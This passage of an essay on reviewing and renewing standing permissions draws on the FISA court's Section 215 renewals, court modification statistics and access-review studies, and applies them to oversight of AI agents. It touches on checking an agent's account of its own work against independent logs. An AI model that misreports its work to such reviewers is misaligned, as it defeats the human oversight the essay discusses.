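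The program could continue without action by Congress until Section 215, the law behind it, expired at the start of June 2015. On June 2, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the law but banned bulk collection under it. The government could still get call records from phone companies through a new procedure, and the old program had 180 days to wind down. *ODNI releases statement on the retention of data collected under section 215* (Blinde, 2015) reproduces an official statement that the court let the program "resume" on June 29, which implies a gap of about four weeks.

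The contrast arises partly because a judge decided every 90 days whether the program complied with existing law, while the expiry date made legislators decide what the law should be. In the Friday example, a security team might similarly confirm every quarter that the agent follows company policy without anyone asking whether the company still wants the records deleted.

But an expiry date doesn't always lead to a careful decision. Congress had already postponed the same law's expiry twice during the program without amending it. By 2015 there had been two years of public argument and conflicting court rulings, so the record doesn't show how much of the change was due to the deadline and how much to the leak. The leak probably gave legislators a reason to change the law, and the deadline made the change harder to put off.

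Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the government then reverted to the 1998 version of the law, except for investigations and offenses that had begun before the lapse. Letting the newer power lapse was presumably easier because the older one remained.

### The rubber-stamp charge

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves 99% of wiretap applications, and critics often call it a rubber stamp for that reason. The court's main reply is that this figure leaves out what happens before the final application. In an October 2013 letter, the court reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had involved substantive changes to the government's information or to the powers granted. The government also withheld some applications entirely, often after learning that a judge would not approve them.

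Official figures for 2025 vary greatly with the method of counting. The Justice Department counts final applications, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts the drafts that the government must normally submit at least seven days before it wants a decision.

| Count for 2025 | Total | Approved unchanged | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 242 | 8 | None reported |
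| Proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 157 | 82 | 18 |

The court changed or refused 3% of applications by the first count and 39% by the second. The second figure was 26% in 2023. Claude Code's users similarly reject many more plans than permission prompts. In both cases, much of the disagreement happens while the proposal is still a draft.

These figures are good evidence that the judges don't sign whatever they receive, but they don't show how important the changes were. KBIA (2013) reported that the court's legal staff might meet with the government two or three times a week, which could mean close scrutiny or a close working relationship.

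Modification rates can also vary for reasons unrelated to how carefully judges read. The court modified 200 of 212 applications for business records in 2012, but only 4 of 170 in 2014, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*. The judges are unlikely to have become so much less careful in two years. The government may have started including terms that the court had been adding.

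The alert list shows a more basic limit of the court's reply. A judge can rewrite the terms of an order and still have no way to discover that the facts in the application are false. The modification rate shows that the court was willing to push back, but how often it caught problems also depended on what it could check.

### Workplace access reviews

An access review is closer to the renewal of agent permissions, because each reviewer has to decide on many standing permissions at once. Companies run these reviews partly to comply with financial and health-privacy rules. Groll (2025) includes a study of a quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, an average of 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and gave no answer on 4.8%.

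Unanswered requests outnumbered revocations by about four to one. If the company had revoked every permission that nobody confirmed, the review would have removed nearly five times as many permissions as it did. The rule for unanswered requests could therefore matter more than the decisions to revoke.

The revocation rate looks low beside an estimate in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), where ten specialists estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. If that were true of this company, its reviewers caught at most about 5% of the excessive permissions. But most of the specialists were consultants who work on the problem for clients, and a company that reviews access every quarter may already have removed the obvious cases. If only 2% of permissions were excessive, the same number of revocations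 could mean that reviewers caught up to 62% of them.

The study in Groll's dissertation also looked for wrong approvals directly. The researchers trained a model on each reviewer's past decisions, then flagged an approval when the other reviewers' models, weighted by relevant experience, tended to reject it. Among 34,744 approvals for one application, a strict setting flagged 33, and experts confirmed 30 as mistakes. These counts do not measure how many mistakes the method missed.

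Some of the errors came from rushing or clicking the wrong button. In another case, a manager revoked permissions for two employees who had left the company, while a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four others. A link to the personnel database would have helped the administrator, but reading the request more carefully would not have.

#### Changing the default answer

Baumer and colleagues tested whether changing the default would lead people to revoke more permissions. They asked 102 people, mostly students, to review 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department. Half were excessive, and a one-page guide gave enough information to identify them. The software preselected "accept" for one group, "reject" for another and nothing for the third. The catch and false-stop rates below are calculated from each group's average accuracy and number of revocations.

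| Preselected answer | Permissions revoked | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 75% | 10% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 66.1 | 74% | 9% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 77.2 | 80% | 16% | 21 minutes |

With "reject" preselected, people revoked more permissions but were no better at telling excessive ones from necessary ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant in the "reject" group rejected everything, adding two to three points to that group's false-stop rate. A lapse default may therefore make reviewers more willing to end permissions without improving their judgment.

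Even the group with no default kept 58% of the permissions when it should have kept half. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people prefer to leave existing arrangements alone. Reviewers at work have another reason to do so. If they revoke a permission a colleague needs, they soon hear about it and take the blame. But an unnecessary permission may go unnoticed for years, and everyone who approved it earlier shares responsibility.

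Better displays have had mixed results. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov built an interface based on what reviewers need to know about users' jobs, their access and the history of the rules. In a test with 340 people, reviews were more efficient with this interface than with two commercial systems in five of seven tasks. Accuracy improved in one task and worsened in another.

Baumer and another researcher on the team worked for a company that sells access-review software, and the team used its product in the experiment. That gives them a reason to stress the problem, though they reported that the default did not improve accuracy.

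### What accompanied the renewals that changed something

New information preceded both major changes to the phone program, in 2009 and 2015. But it was not enough by itself, because the court kept renewing the program for well over a year after the leak. The judges had decided that the program was legal, and evidence that it did little good was mainly relevant to Congress. New information seems most useful when it reaches someone whose job is to act on it.

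The reviewer also has to be able to refuse. Judge Walton could restrict the program in 2009 because the NSA needed the court's permission to continue. But the court had the same power during the ten or so renewals when it failed to notice the problem. Similarly, managers in an access review can revoke a permission with a click but seldom do.

An independent source of facts might have exposed the alert list error much earlier. The Justice Department was only partly independent, since it also represented the NSA before the court, but its involvement was enough to reveal the error. For an agent's permission, the equivalent would be a renewal notice that takes its figures from the database's log instead of the agent's account of its work. Outside advice doesn't always change the result. In June 2015 the court heard from outside advisers before it approved the 180-day transition, according to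 Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases update on NSA bulk collection program*. The advisers had less to influence because Congress had already provided for that transition.

Finally, people refuse more readily when the consequences are tolerable. Judge Walton restricted searches without losing the records, and Congress ended bulk collection with a transition period and a replacement. The access reviews suggest that this is not enough on its own, since managers rarely revoke permissions even though the resulting interruptions are usually short. A reviewer can also withhold approval without causing a lapse. In 2011 the court would not approve, as submitted, the government's applications under Section 702, a related surveillance power. A series of extensions kept the power in force, according to emptywheel's *Annual FISC Report Suggests the Court Did Not Approve Any Section 702* (2017).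 Such extensions give both sides time to fix a problem, but they let the disputed activity continue in the meantime.
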